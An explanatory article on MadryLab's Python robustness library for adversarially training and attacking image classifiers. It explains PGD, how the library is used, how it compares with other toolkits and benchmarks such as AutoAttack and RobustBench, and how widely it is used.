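# The MadryLab robustness library: how it compares with other adversarial robustness toolkits, and whether it is maintained

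## What the robustness library does

The robustness library is a Python package for training, attacking and studying image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture. Students in Aleksander Madry's lab at MIT released it in August 2019, and anyone can install it with `pip install robustness`. It runs on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. "Robustness" here means adversarial robustness: a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone alters the picture on purpose to mislead it. (Dan Hendrycks's code repository of the same name is unrelated. It holds benchmarks for image corruptions such as blur and noise.)

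### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal definition, which treats an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. Given an image x with correct label y, a second image x + δ is adversarial if the classifier gives it a label other than y and its distance from x stays within a fixed limit ε, called the perturbation budget.

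The library mostly measures an attacker's budget in one of two ways. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every value by up to eight levels. An L2 budget is shared across all the values. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 (about 128 levels) to one of them or about 2.3 levels to all of them. An L2 ε therefore can't be compared directly with an L-infinity ε.

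Changes this small can do harm partly because their effects add up across the image. Suppose the model behaves roughly linearly near x, with a weight on each input value. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the damaging direction shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum has one term per input value, which makes 150,528 terms for a standard 224 × 224 colour image. Godfrey and colleagues measured how attack success grows with the budget and with the number of values an attacker may change, and their curves fit this account well.

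### Adversarial training and PGD

The library's main defence, adversarial training, means training a model on adversarial examples generated afresh as training goes along. Its standard formulation comes from the same lab. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the ordinary training loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

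$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, (x, y) an image and its label drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and L the loss, which grows as the network's output gets further from the right label. Attacking the network means finding the allowed change δ to each image that raises the loss most (the inner maximum). Training it means finding the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss (the outer minimum), so it makes sense for one package to do both.

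The inner problem is the hard part because the loss of a deep network is highly non-concave in δ. It has many separate peaks, and a method that climbs uphill can get stuck on a low one. Earlier work avoided this difficulty by treating the loss as linear near x. This gives a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Training on FGSM examples can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples but 0.0% of the examples from a seven-step attack with the same ε.

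That seven-step attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and, after each one, brings the perturbation back within the allowed budget. PGD doesn't solve the inner problem exactly either, but there is experimental support for using it. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual test images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Because PGD can miss the true inner maximum, the loss it finds is a lower bound on that maximum, and a model's accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst possible attack.

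Once PGD has found a damaging δ, training proceeds as usual, updating the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to them at x + δ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, says that a non-zero gradient taken at an inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the whole objective. Its assumptions don't strictly hold here, since common network layers aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the 2017 experiments. Training takes more computing time because seven-step PGD adds seven gradient computations to every update of the weights.

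One PGD step under an L-infinity budget looks like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The sign function reduces the gradient to the direction that raises the loss for each input value, and α is the step size. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to a distance of ε. The L2 version, whose code appears in MadryLab's *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. If the length of the total change exceeds ε, the code shrinks it to ε. It then clips every value to the range 0 to 1 so that the result is still an image.

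To measure the models it released, MadryLab ran PGD with 20 steps and again with 100, and set the step size by a rule:

$$\alpha = \frac{2.5 \times \varepsilon}{\text{number of steps}}$$

At ε = 8/255, this gives a step size of 1/255 for 20 steps and 0.2/255 for 100 steps. In both cases the steps add up to 20/255, two and a half times the budget. The total can exceed the budget because the budget limits only the attacked image's distance from the original, which the projection enforces after every step.

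The steps add up to more than ε because a value rarely moves in one direction throughout the attack. Suppose a colour value starts at level 100 and may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If its gradient never changes sign, the 20-step attack moves it to 108 in eight steps and the projection cancels the other twelve. But the sign can flip as the rest of the image changes, and a value that has climbed to 104 then needs twelve more steps to reach 92. An attack may also begin at a random point inside the budget. A value that begins at 95 needs 13 steps to reach 108. If the steps added up to only eight levels, it would stop at 103, and the attack would be weaker than its stated ε suggests. Godfrey and colleagues found this problem in their own experiments, where some standard step sizes left the effective budget well below the nominal one. Crossing the whole allowed range takes 2ε, so 2.5ε leaves a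 little to spare.

The rule is a convention, and the lab has not always followed it. The 2017 paper trained its CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of two pixel levels each at a budget of eight, a total of 1.75ε. The library's sample training script uses 20 steps of size 1.5 at an L2 budget of 0.5, where the rule would give a step size of 0.0625. Every step of size 1.5 lands outside the allowed ball and the projection returns it to the surface, so (clipping aside) the attack never tries a point in the interior. The settings to use for reproducing the lab's published accuracies are the rule's, not the sample script's.

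### Three ways of using it

The students describe three uses on the front page of the documentation, MadryLab's *robustness package*.

The simplest way to use the library is to train or test a model from the command line, without writing code. The user runs `robustness.main` and names a dataset, a network architecture and an output folder. MadryLab's *Training and evaluating networks via command line* explains that the `--adv-train` flag selects ordinary training when set to 0 and adversarial training when set to 1. For adversarial training, the user must also supply a norm, a perturbation budget and a step size; the number of PGD steps defaults to seven. The `--eval-only` flag skips training and reports the accuracy of a saved model. With `--adv-eval 1`, the report includes robust accuracy, the share of test images the model classifies correctly under the specified attack.

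The library can also change inputs with a model that someone has already trained. It does this through a wrapper, which MadryLab's *robustness.attacker module* documents under the name `AttackerModel`. Any PyTorch classifier can go inside. Calling the wrapped model on an image gives a prediction as usual, and calling it with `make_adv=True` and a label runs PGD first and returns the altered image along with the prediction. By default the attack pushes the image away from the label. With `targeted=True` it pushes the image towards a label of the user's choice. (The front-page sample of this call doesn't run as printed: it lacks a comma and passes `make_adv` as a variable that nothing defines. The code in the walkthrough has the correct form.)

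PGD adjusts an image to raise or lower some number, so the user can replace the classification loss with another function and use PGD for purposes other than attacks. One of the lab's examples is representation inversion. A network's representation of an image is the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. The example starts from grey noise and takes 10,000 steps towards an image whose representation matches that of a given photograph, which gives an idea of what information the network has kept. It sets the L2 budget to 1,000, but two 32 × 32 colour images can be at most about 55 apart, so the budget doesn't limit the search.

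Feature visualisation works in a similar way, by searching for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit in the network. Many units are ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input, and a unit stuck at zero gives the search no gradient to follow. The library's `fake_relu` option leaves the last ReLU layer's output unchanged but lets the gradient through as if there were no cut-off. The search can also adjust an image's Fourier components, its patterns of coarse and fine variation, instead of its pixels, which tends to give nicer-looking pictures. The library can also estimate gradients from a model's outputs on randomly perturbed copies of the input, for cases where the attacker can query the model but not look inside it.

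Researchers can also import the package into their own code. MadryLab's *Using robustness as a general training library (Part 2)* shows how to replace the parts of training that researchers most often want to change. Users can supply a new training loss and a matching loss for the attacker. They can add functions called hooks that run after every iteration or epoch (a full pass through the training data), for instance to record the size of the weights. Wrappers around the data can add random errors to a tenth of the labels in each batch, or scramble all the labels once at the start. Adding new datasets and architectures takes more work, and users have to download and edit the library's source to use them from the command line.

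### One training run, call by call

A typical script begins with a dataset object, such as `CIFAR('/path/to/cifar')`. This object holds the file path, the number of classes, the image transformations for training and testing, and the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the network's inputs. Its `make_loaders` method returns two loaders, one for batches of training images and one for batches of validation images.

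The script then passes the dataset to `make_and_restore_model` with the name of an architecture, such as `resnet50`. According to MadryLab's *robustness.model_utils module*, this function returns the model and the checkpoint it came from, if there was one. A checkpoint is a file holding a trained model's weights, sometimes with other saved Python objects. If given the path to a checkpoint, the function loads it; otherwise it builds a new network. It returns the model inside the attack wrapper, which takes the mean and standard deviation from the dataset object and normalises the inputs. This design is useful because the attack works on raw values between 0 and 1, so a budget ε of 8/255 means eight intensity levels. When normalisation happens outside the model, it is easy to apply ε on the wrong scale without noticing.

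The script then lists some of the settings. A helper function, described in MadryLab's *Using robustness as a general training library (Part 1)*, fills in defaults for the others, some of which depend on the dataset, and raises an error if a required setting is missing. Finally, `train_model` takes the settings, the model and the two loaders, and runs the training. If `adv_train` is 1, it attacks each batch before training on it. The `use_best` argument, listed in MadryLab's *robustness.train module*, makes the library train on the PGD step with the highest loss instead of the last one.

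The last argument to `train_model` is a store, which comes from a separate package, cox. In *Cox*, Engstrom and Ilyas (2019) describe it as a lightweight framework for designing and managing experiments, which they wrote after their own struggles with keeping results in loose files. Each run gets a randomly named folder of tables, whose columns the user declares in advance. One table holds the settings, another records accuracy and loss during training, and a third holds checkpoints. A reader function can then join the tables from hundreds of runs into one, so finding which step size gave the best result, for example, takes a line or two of code. Cox also writes logs for TensorBoard, a program for plotting training curves. Cox works with any Python code, not just code for adversarial examples.

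### Authors, purpose and released models

The citation on the library's documentation site lists Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras as its authors, and a later version in the README adds Hadi Salman. Tsipras was also an author of the 2017 paper. In the first release, MadryLab's *Tools for Robustness*, the citation's author field was empty. The statement of purpose has hardly changed since that release. The students made the package "to make training, evaluating, and exploring neural networks flexible and easy", and they used it in almost all their projects, "whether they involve adversarial training or not!" Elsewhere they write that it saved them a great deal of time on boilerplate, the routine code that every experiment needs.

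The library's aim is broader than its name suggests. The repository's one-line description, as recorded by ecosyste.ms, mentions "a focus on adversarial robustness", but puts experimenting with, training and evaluating neural networks first. The design reflects that order. Most of the options in `train_model` would suit any training program, and the attacks are essentially one algorithm, PGD, with interchangeable norms, losses and ways of getting a gradient.

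MadryLab released pretrained models along with the code. All of them are ResNet-50s, a common 50-layer image network. Each was trained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A training budget of 0 means ordinary training.

| Dataset | Norm | Training budgets (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0, 8/255 |
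| ImageNet | L2 | 0, 3.0 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 0, 4/255, 8/255 |

The lab reused the settings from standard training for the robust models, without any tuning. It expected that tuning would raise their robust accuracy by a few percentage points.

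## Training, attacking and measuring: how the toolkits differ

Work on adversarial robustness involves three separate tasks: training models to resist attack, attacking finished models by searching for inputs that fool them, and measuring robustness so that models can be compared fairly. The robustness library is mainly for training. CleverHans, Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) mainly provide collections of attacks to run on a model the user supplies. AutoAttack and RobustBench are for measuring robustness.

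### The attack libraries

CleverHans is one of the oldest of these packages. It provides reference versions of published attacks so that researchers testing different defences can use the same code. Its developers argued that without shared code, a high robust accuracy could mean either that the model is strong or that the attack was badly written. Foolbox provides one set of attacks that runs on models in any of three frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. ART is the broadest of the three toolkits. It works with many frameworks, handles tables, audio and video as well as images, and includes defences as well as attacks.

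In June 2024, Catal and Günther compared these packages with several others for *AdvSecureNet* (2024), the paper introducing their own toolkit. They counted each package's attacks and defences and timed some common tasks. In one test, each package ran 20 steps of PGD on every image in the CIFAR-10 training set, using a ResNet-50 and a single consumer graphics card.

| Toolkit | Attacks | Defences | 20-step PGD (minutes) |
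|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 60 | 37 | 11.0 |
| Foolbox | 31 | none | 3.67 |
| Ares | 28 | 3 | 3.05 |
| AdverTorch | 17 | 3 | 3.63 |
| CleverHans | 8 | 1 | 3.87 |
| AdvSecureNet | 8 | 2 | 3.48 |

The comparison omits the robustness library, which would do poorly on a count of attacks because it has essentially one.

Twenty steps of PGD require the same 20 gradient computations in any package, so it makes sense that five of the six times are close together. ART took about three times as long, and Catal and Günther don't explain why. But one epoch of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 4.87 minutes with ART, 5.07 with AdvSecureNet and 15.9 with Ares. AdvSecureNet's main advantage is that it can use several graphics cards at once. With seven, its PGD time fell to 1.78 minutes. Catal and Günther did not report how many images each package's PGD fooled, so their timings don't show which version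 is the stronger attack.

### The same attack in different code

Implementations of the same attack can differ a great deal in strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, AdvLib, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust, and from the original authors' code where available. It did not include the robustness library.

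They let every attack make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, and recorded the smallest perturbation that worked. From these records they drew a curve of the model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. A strong attack brings the curve down quickly and leaves little area under it. They scored each attack by comparing its curve with the curve for the best result that any attack achieved on each image:

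$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best results bring robust accuracy to zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The final score is an average over several models.

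One of the attacks was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with budgets in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. The test capped the number of passes, and ART's version reached the cap before it could try smaller budgets. Without a cap, extra starting points would normally make an attack stronger, so ART's low score partly reflects the cap. Still, someone who ran both versions on default settings under such a cap would get very different results for the same model.

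Cinà and colleagues also reported five programming errors. For example, Foolbox's version of one attack could crash while projecting an image back into the allowed budget, and TorchAttacks' version of another failed on certain labels. A weak attack that runs normally is worse, because it is harder to notice than these errors and makes the model look more robust than it is. The highest-scoring implementations mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox and the original authors.

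### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, takes most of these choices away from the person running the test. The user supplies a model, a norm and a budget, and the standard version fixes everything else. It runs four attacks in order:

1. APGD-CE starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and returns to the best point found so far. It tries to raise cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.
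2. APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. The standard version steers the image towards several wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

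The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Logits are the raw scores a network gives to each class before turning them into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves every predicted label the same but makes the network far more confident, and the gradient of cross-entropy can then shrink until the computer rounds it to zero. PGD stalls, though the model is no harder to fool. The basic form of the DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

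$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. The loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. Square Attack covers models whose gradients are misleading for other reasons, a problem called gradient masking.

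An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models this way. In all but one case, they found a lower robust accuracy than the paper introducing the defence had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack at the same budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues write in *RobustBench* that there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and that it was often unclear which methods worked. They accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices when classifying, and don't run an optimisation loop for each input. In their view, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

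People can also design defences to do well on a fixed test. Croce and colleagues therefore invite adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, and record the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. The AutoAttack code now checks for signs that its standard version is unsuitable for a model, according to its README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

RobustBench also has a collection of trained models, the Model Zoo, from which a user can load a model by name in one line of code. Croce and colleagues show how the toolkits work together by loading one of these models, attacking it with Foolbox and scoring it with AutoAttack. The model correctly classifies 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images without any attack and 29 under Foolbox's PGD. AutoAttack's APGD-CE lowers the count from 46 to 27, and APGD-DLR lowers it to 26. Fifty images are too few to rank attacks, and the same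 model scores 59.53% in the full test.

### Where the jobs overlap

Some of these tools can do more than one job. ART can train models adversarially, and CleverHans has one defence. The robustness library has its own PGD attack and can report a model's robust accuracy.

ART and the robustness library overlap most in adversarial training, but they suit different users. In ART, adversarial training is one of 37 defences, and users can apply it to an existing model in one of several frameworks. The robustness library works only with PyTorch and is built around the training run. Its PGD attack is enough to train a model and check progress. A researcher who wants to try ten attacks on a finished model would do better with Foolbox or ART.

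Published feature tables do not always show these differences accurately. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an Alibaba toolkit for training and testing robust vision models, and compares it with nine others. Its table has five columns: adversarial robustness benchmarks, adversarial robustness training methods, benchmarks for robustness to shifts in the data such as blur or changes of style, training methods for robustness to those shifts, and analytical tools. The table lists Foolbox as having robust training methods, whereas Catal and Günther count no defences in it. Their entry fits better, since Foolbox is a collection of attacks.

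The table gives the robustness library two ticks, but it should have at least three, because the library can train models adversarially, test them under attack, and analyse what they have learned, for example through feature visualisation.

### One model, two scores

The library can report robust accuracy, but that does not necessarily make it a measurement tool. The README of MadryLab's *robustness* gives each released model's accuracy under the lab's own PGD attack, and RobustBench gives AutoAttack scores for three of the same models, under the name Engstrom2019Robustness. In the table below, each model is tested at the perturbation budget used in its training. A dash means RobustBench's model collection has no score.

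| Training data and budget | Unaltered images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.25 | 92.77% | 81.19% | – |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 90.83% | 70.11% | 69.24% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 1.0 | 81.62% | 52.61% | – |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% |
| ImageNet, L2, 3.0 | 57.90% | 35.09% | – |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.38% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 8/255 | 47.91% | 19.52% | – |

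The clearest comparison comes from the CIFAR-10 model with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Of the 10,000 test images, the model classified 5,329 correctly under the lab's PGD attack and 4,925 under AutoAttack, so it classified at least 404 images correctly under PGD but misclassified them under AutoAttack.

Running PGD for longer would probably have found few of them. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowered the model's score only from 53.49% to 53.29%, a difference of 20 images, and the lab saw no reason to try more steps. The small change suggests that PGD had nearly finished raising the loss, though a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label.

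Suppose an attacker can reach two altered versions of an image. In the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92, and the network still classifies the image correctly. In the second, the correct class gets 0.45 and a single wrong class gets 0.50. The loss is lower, about 0.80, but the network misclassifies the image. An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the first version and fails, while an attack that targets one wrong class can find the second. The 100,000 restarts in the lab's 2017 paper don't rule out this kind of failure, because the paper compared the losses they reached.

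AttackBench offers some support for this explanation. On ImageNet models with L-infinity budgets, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib's used the DLR loss. RobustBench publishes only the combined AutoAttack result for the library's model, which doesn't show how many of the 404 images each attack accounts for.

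The gap also varies between models, so subtracting a fixed amount from a PGD score does not reliably give the AutoAttack score. The gap is 0.87 points, or 87 images, for the CIFAR-10 model with an L2 budget of 0.5. It is about four points for the ImageNet model, though this comparison is rougher because RobustBench uses a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images.

This matters when people compare models. The library's CIFAR-10 model is 71st of the 76 entries in RobustBench's table of downloadable models for this budget. Comparing its PGD score of 53.29% with the other models' AutoAttack scores would make it appear to beat seven models that rank above it. MadryLab's figure was not unusually high relative to the model's AutoAttack score. Another model in the collection, from a 2020 paper on overfitting in adversarial training, had a reported robust accuracy of 58% and scored 53.42% under AutoAttack.

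The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, more than 24 points higher than the library's model. It is a much larger network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, so the training software alone doesn't explain the difference. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models on the leaderboard in July 2026, none from later than 2024.

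AutoAttack, like PGD, can only give an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, so RobustBench also considers results from other attacks. The second entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. But it contains an added step that interferes with gradients, and an attack that approximates the gradient through that step lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks it by the lower figure. Bunzel's study ranks models by their AutoAttack scores alone and names this one the most robust.

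Bunzel mainly complains that papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training, which hides how much accuracy is lost to robust training. MadryLab's README includes this comparison. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 95.25% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 87.03% for the L-infinity model. This drop of 8.22 points is close to the 7.92-point average Bunzel found among CIFAR-10 models with an exact architectural match. Robust accuracy under the lab's PGD attack rises from zero to 53.29%.

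Training against larger attacks lowers accuracy more and doesn't always make a model more robust. On ImageNet, the model trained at 8/255 is 14.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the one trained at 4/255, and it does no better against attacks of size 4/255. But on CIFAR-10, the model trained against L2 attacks of size 0.5 resists attacks of size 0.25 slightly better than the model trained for that size (82.31% accuracy versus 81.19%).

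### What EasyRobust compared

Mao and colleagues also compare trained models. In their ImageNet results, a ResNet-50 labelled "Robustness", for the MadryLab package, scores 34.96% under AutoAttack, and one trained with EasyRobust scores 34.9%, a difference of about three images out of the 5,000 tested.

The first model's accuracies, 64.02% on unaltered images and 34.96% under attack, exactly match a RobustBench entry from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a 2020 paper by Hadi Salman and colleagues. MadryLab lists the paper's code among the projects that use the library and hosts the paper's checkpoints in *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), so the label is fair. But a reader could easily take the score for that of the ImageNet ResNet-50 that MadryLab released with the library, which is a different model and scores 29.22%.

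The two MadryLab models have the same architecture and were trained with the same package, but their scores differ by 5.74 points, probably mostly because of their training settings. Changing the settings within one package can affect the score far more than the three-image gap with EasyRobust, so that near-tie is weak evidence about which package is better for training.

RobustBench includes a Model Zoo as well as a leaderboard, with 75 adversarially robust CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 budget alone. It doesn't supply the training code behind its models, and in that sense Mao and colleagues are right that packages such as RobustBench don't implement robust methods. But they overlook the Model Zoo when they write that these packages "only support the benchmarking leaderboard". One of the Model Zoo's ImageNet models is the same Salman ResNet-50 that they used in their own comparison.

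## How widely the library is used

The robustness library had 946 stars on GitHub in August 2026, far fewer than the three attack libraries and slightly more than AutoAttack or RobustBench. A star is a bookmark, so it shows only that someone was once interested. Downloads, citations and published studies are better measures of use, but each misses much of it, and they often give conflicting results.

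### Stars and downloads

The table gives recent figures for all six tools. A fork is a user's own copy of a repository on GitHub. PyPI is the public index that `pip` installs from, and conda-forge is a similar collection for the conda installer.

| Tool | Stars | Forks | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness library | 946 (Aug 2026) | 179 (Aug 2026) | 13,636 in total, conda-forge (about Apr 2026) |
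| CleverHans | 6,426 (May 2026) | 1,403 (Sept 2025) | 209 a week, PyPI (May 2026) |
| Foolbox | 2,966 (June 2026) | 438 (June 2026) | 13,827 a month, PyPI (June 2026) |
| ART | about 6,000 (May 2026) | about 1,300 (May 2026) | 27,716 in 30 days, PyPI (mid-2026) |
| AutoAttack | 714 (Sept 2025) | 120 (Sept 2025) | – |
| RobustBench | 770 (Feb 2026) | 100 (Aug 2025) | – |

The library's star and fork counts come from Madry Lab's GitHub page. Those for the other toolkits come from tracking sites: SourcePulse's *cleverhans* and ecosyste.ms for CleverHans, ecosyste.ms for Foolbox and AutoAttack, and beam's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* for ART. The table has no download figures for RobustBench or AutoAttack, and PyPI counts would be a poor measure of their use. Croce and colleagues recommend installing RobustBench from GitHub, which also installs AutoAttack, and PyPI doesn't record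 these installs.

CleverHans has the most stars of the three attack libraries but by far the lowest download rate. DepScope's *cleverhans* lists 209 downloads a week, or roughly 900 a month. Foolbox has fewer than half as many stars but about 15 times the downloads. People seldom remove stars, so an old project like CleverHans, which dates from 2016, keeps those it collected when it was popular. It still gained 12 stars in a recent 30-day period, two years after its code last changed.

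Growth in stars is a better guide to current interest than the total. Catal and Günther's paper listed 4,600 stars for ART in June 2024, 6,100 for CleverHans and 2,700 for Foolbox. By mid-2026 ART had gained about 30%, Foolbox 10% and CleverHans 5%. The robustness library has also grown slowly. ecosyste.ms recorded 911 stars in October 2024, and the library gained 35 over the next 22 months to reach 946. Its forks fell from 181 to 179, which can happen when people delete their copies. It still has more stars than the other five projects featured on the lab's GitHub page combined (875).

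Star counts can also understate a tool's importance. AutoAttack has the fewest stars of the six, but every model on the RobustBench leaderboard must be evaluated with it.

Downloads are closer to use, but many of them are automatic. According to PyPI Stats, some organisations keep a mirror, a full copy of PyPI, for security or in case the original is unavailable. A mirror downloads every version of every package that it doesn't already have. Continuous integration (CI) servers add more downloads because they rebuild and test a project whenever its code changes, often reinstalling every package it needs. One busy project can therefore produce more downloads than a large group of researchers. The official Python guide, *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, shows that PyPI logs the program that made each download, so an analyst can filter out known mirrors, but not CI servers, which usually install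 with `pip` just as people do.

ART has been downloaded 1,904,906 times, including CI traffic, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. Over a recent quarter, 37% of its downloads were of versions older than the latest. Scripts that install a fixed version every time they run would produce this pattern, though some people will have chosen an old version on purpose.

Monthly figures are also unstable. In 2025, ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* page showed 4,305 PyPI downloads of Foolbox in a month. The figure for June 2026 is more than three times as high, although Foolbox released no new version in between and gained only 71 stars. The number of users may have tripled, but a few automated systems could also account for the increase.

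Most conda-forge downloads of MadryLab's robustness library appear to be automated. The package has four builds there, with between 3,079 and 3,695 downloads each. Conda normally installs the newest build, so if people accounted for most of the downloads, that build should be far ahead. But the oldest build, which was current for only about a month in 2020, has 3,461 downloads, 94% as many as the newest, which has been current for nearly five years.

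If automated systems downloaded each of the four builds 3,079 times, as often as the least popular one was downloaded, they would account for 12,316 of the 13,636 downloads, leaving about 1,300 for everyone else. This estimate is rough because older builds have had more time to collect automatic downloads. It also leaves out anyone who installed the library with `pip`, the method the lab recommends, or copied the source code from GitHub.

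### Citations

A citation at least shows that a researcher thought the library worth mentioning. MadryLab asks people to cite the library if they use either the package or its pretrained models, so a citation alone doesn't show which they used.

The suggested reference is a software entry with a title, authors, a year and a web address, but no journal or conference. There are two versions, one with Hadi Salman's name and one without, and MadryLab's package listing on PyPI still has the older one. Citation indexes match references by such details, so they can split one piece of software into several records or miss some references.

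Even a complete citation count for the software entry would not be comparable with a paper's. Researchers cite the lab's 2017 paper when they discuss PGD or adversarial training, and many of them have never run the lab's code. Citations of a software entry come mostly from users who remember to credit their tools, so a paper could have many times more citations without having led to more use.

Foolbox's developers ask users to cite two papers, a 2017 workshop paper and a 2020 article in the *Journal of Open Source Software*. Adding the two papers' citation totals would therefore count anyone who follows the instructions twice. Citation counts for the robustness library are more likely to understate its use than overstate it, because someone who downloads one of its models through RobustBench may cite only RobustBench, and someone who uses a model from one of the lab's later papers may cite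 only that paper.

### What the lab did with it

The clearest evidence of use comes from the lab's own README, which lists six research projects from 2019 to 2021 built on the library. Several use the same search as an adversarial attack, but for quite different purposes.

*Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations via Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is about what a network's internal representation of an image retains. With an ordinary network, it is easy to find two images that look nothing alike to a person but have almost the same representation. The lab found that this is much harder with an adversarially trained network, so inverting its representation of a dog photograph usually gives a picture that looks like that dog.

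*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) takes this further. Changing an image to raise a robust classifier's score for "dog" produces recognisable dog features, whereas the same procedure with an ordinary classifier produces something close to noise. The lab used one robust classifier to generate images, fill in missing regions, sharpen low-resolution pictures and turn rough sketches into more realistic images, tasks that usually required separate, specialised models at the time.

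The best known of the six may be *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Transfer learning means taking a network trained on one dataset and adapting it to another, usually smaller one. The lab found that robust models often do better than ordinary models on the new task, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. The best perturbation budget varied from task to task, so the study needed many models trained at different budgets.

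In *Unadversarial Examples* (2020), the lab searched for surface patterns that make an object easier for a classifier to recognise, the opposite of an adversarial attack. Classifiers recognised objects with these patterns more reliably, including in simulated bad weather. The method is useful when whoever designs an object also wants a machine to recognise it, as with a landing pad for a drone.

*BREEDS* (2020) mainly studies how models handle unfamiliar types of a familiar category, rather than attacks. It groups ImageNet classes into broader categories, trains a model on some classes in each category and tests it on others. For example, a model might be trained to recognize dogs using one set of breeds and then tested on different breeds. Accuracy dropped sharply, and existing methods for making models more robust recovered only part of the loss.

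*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) considers an attacker who can change one small patch of an image in any way. The defence classifies many views of the image, each showing only a narrow strip, and takes a vote. A small patch can appear in only a few strips, so if the winning class is far enough ahead, no patch of that size can change the result. The lab found that vision transformers, a type of network that processes an image in small blocks, gave stronger guarantees than the networks used before. They were also much faster, because they can skip the blocks outside the strip.

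These six projects show that the package served as general research software, as its authors intended. They are weaker evidence of adoption, since most of the people involved either wrote the library or worked with its authors.

### Use outside the lab

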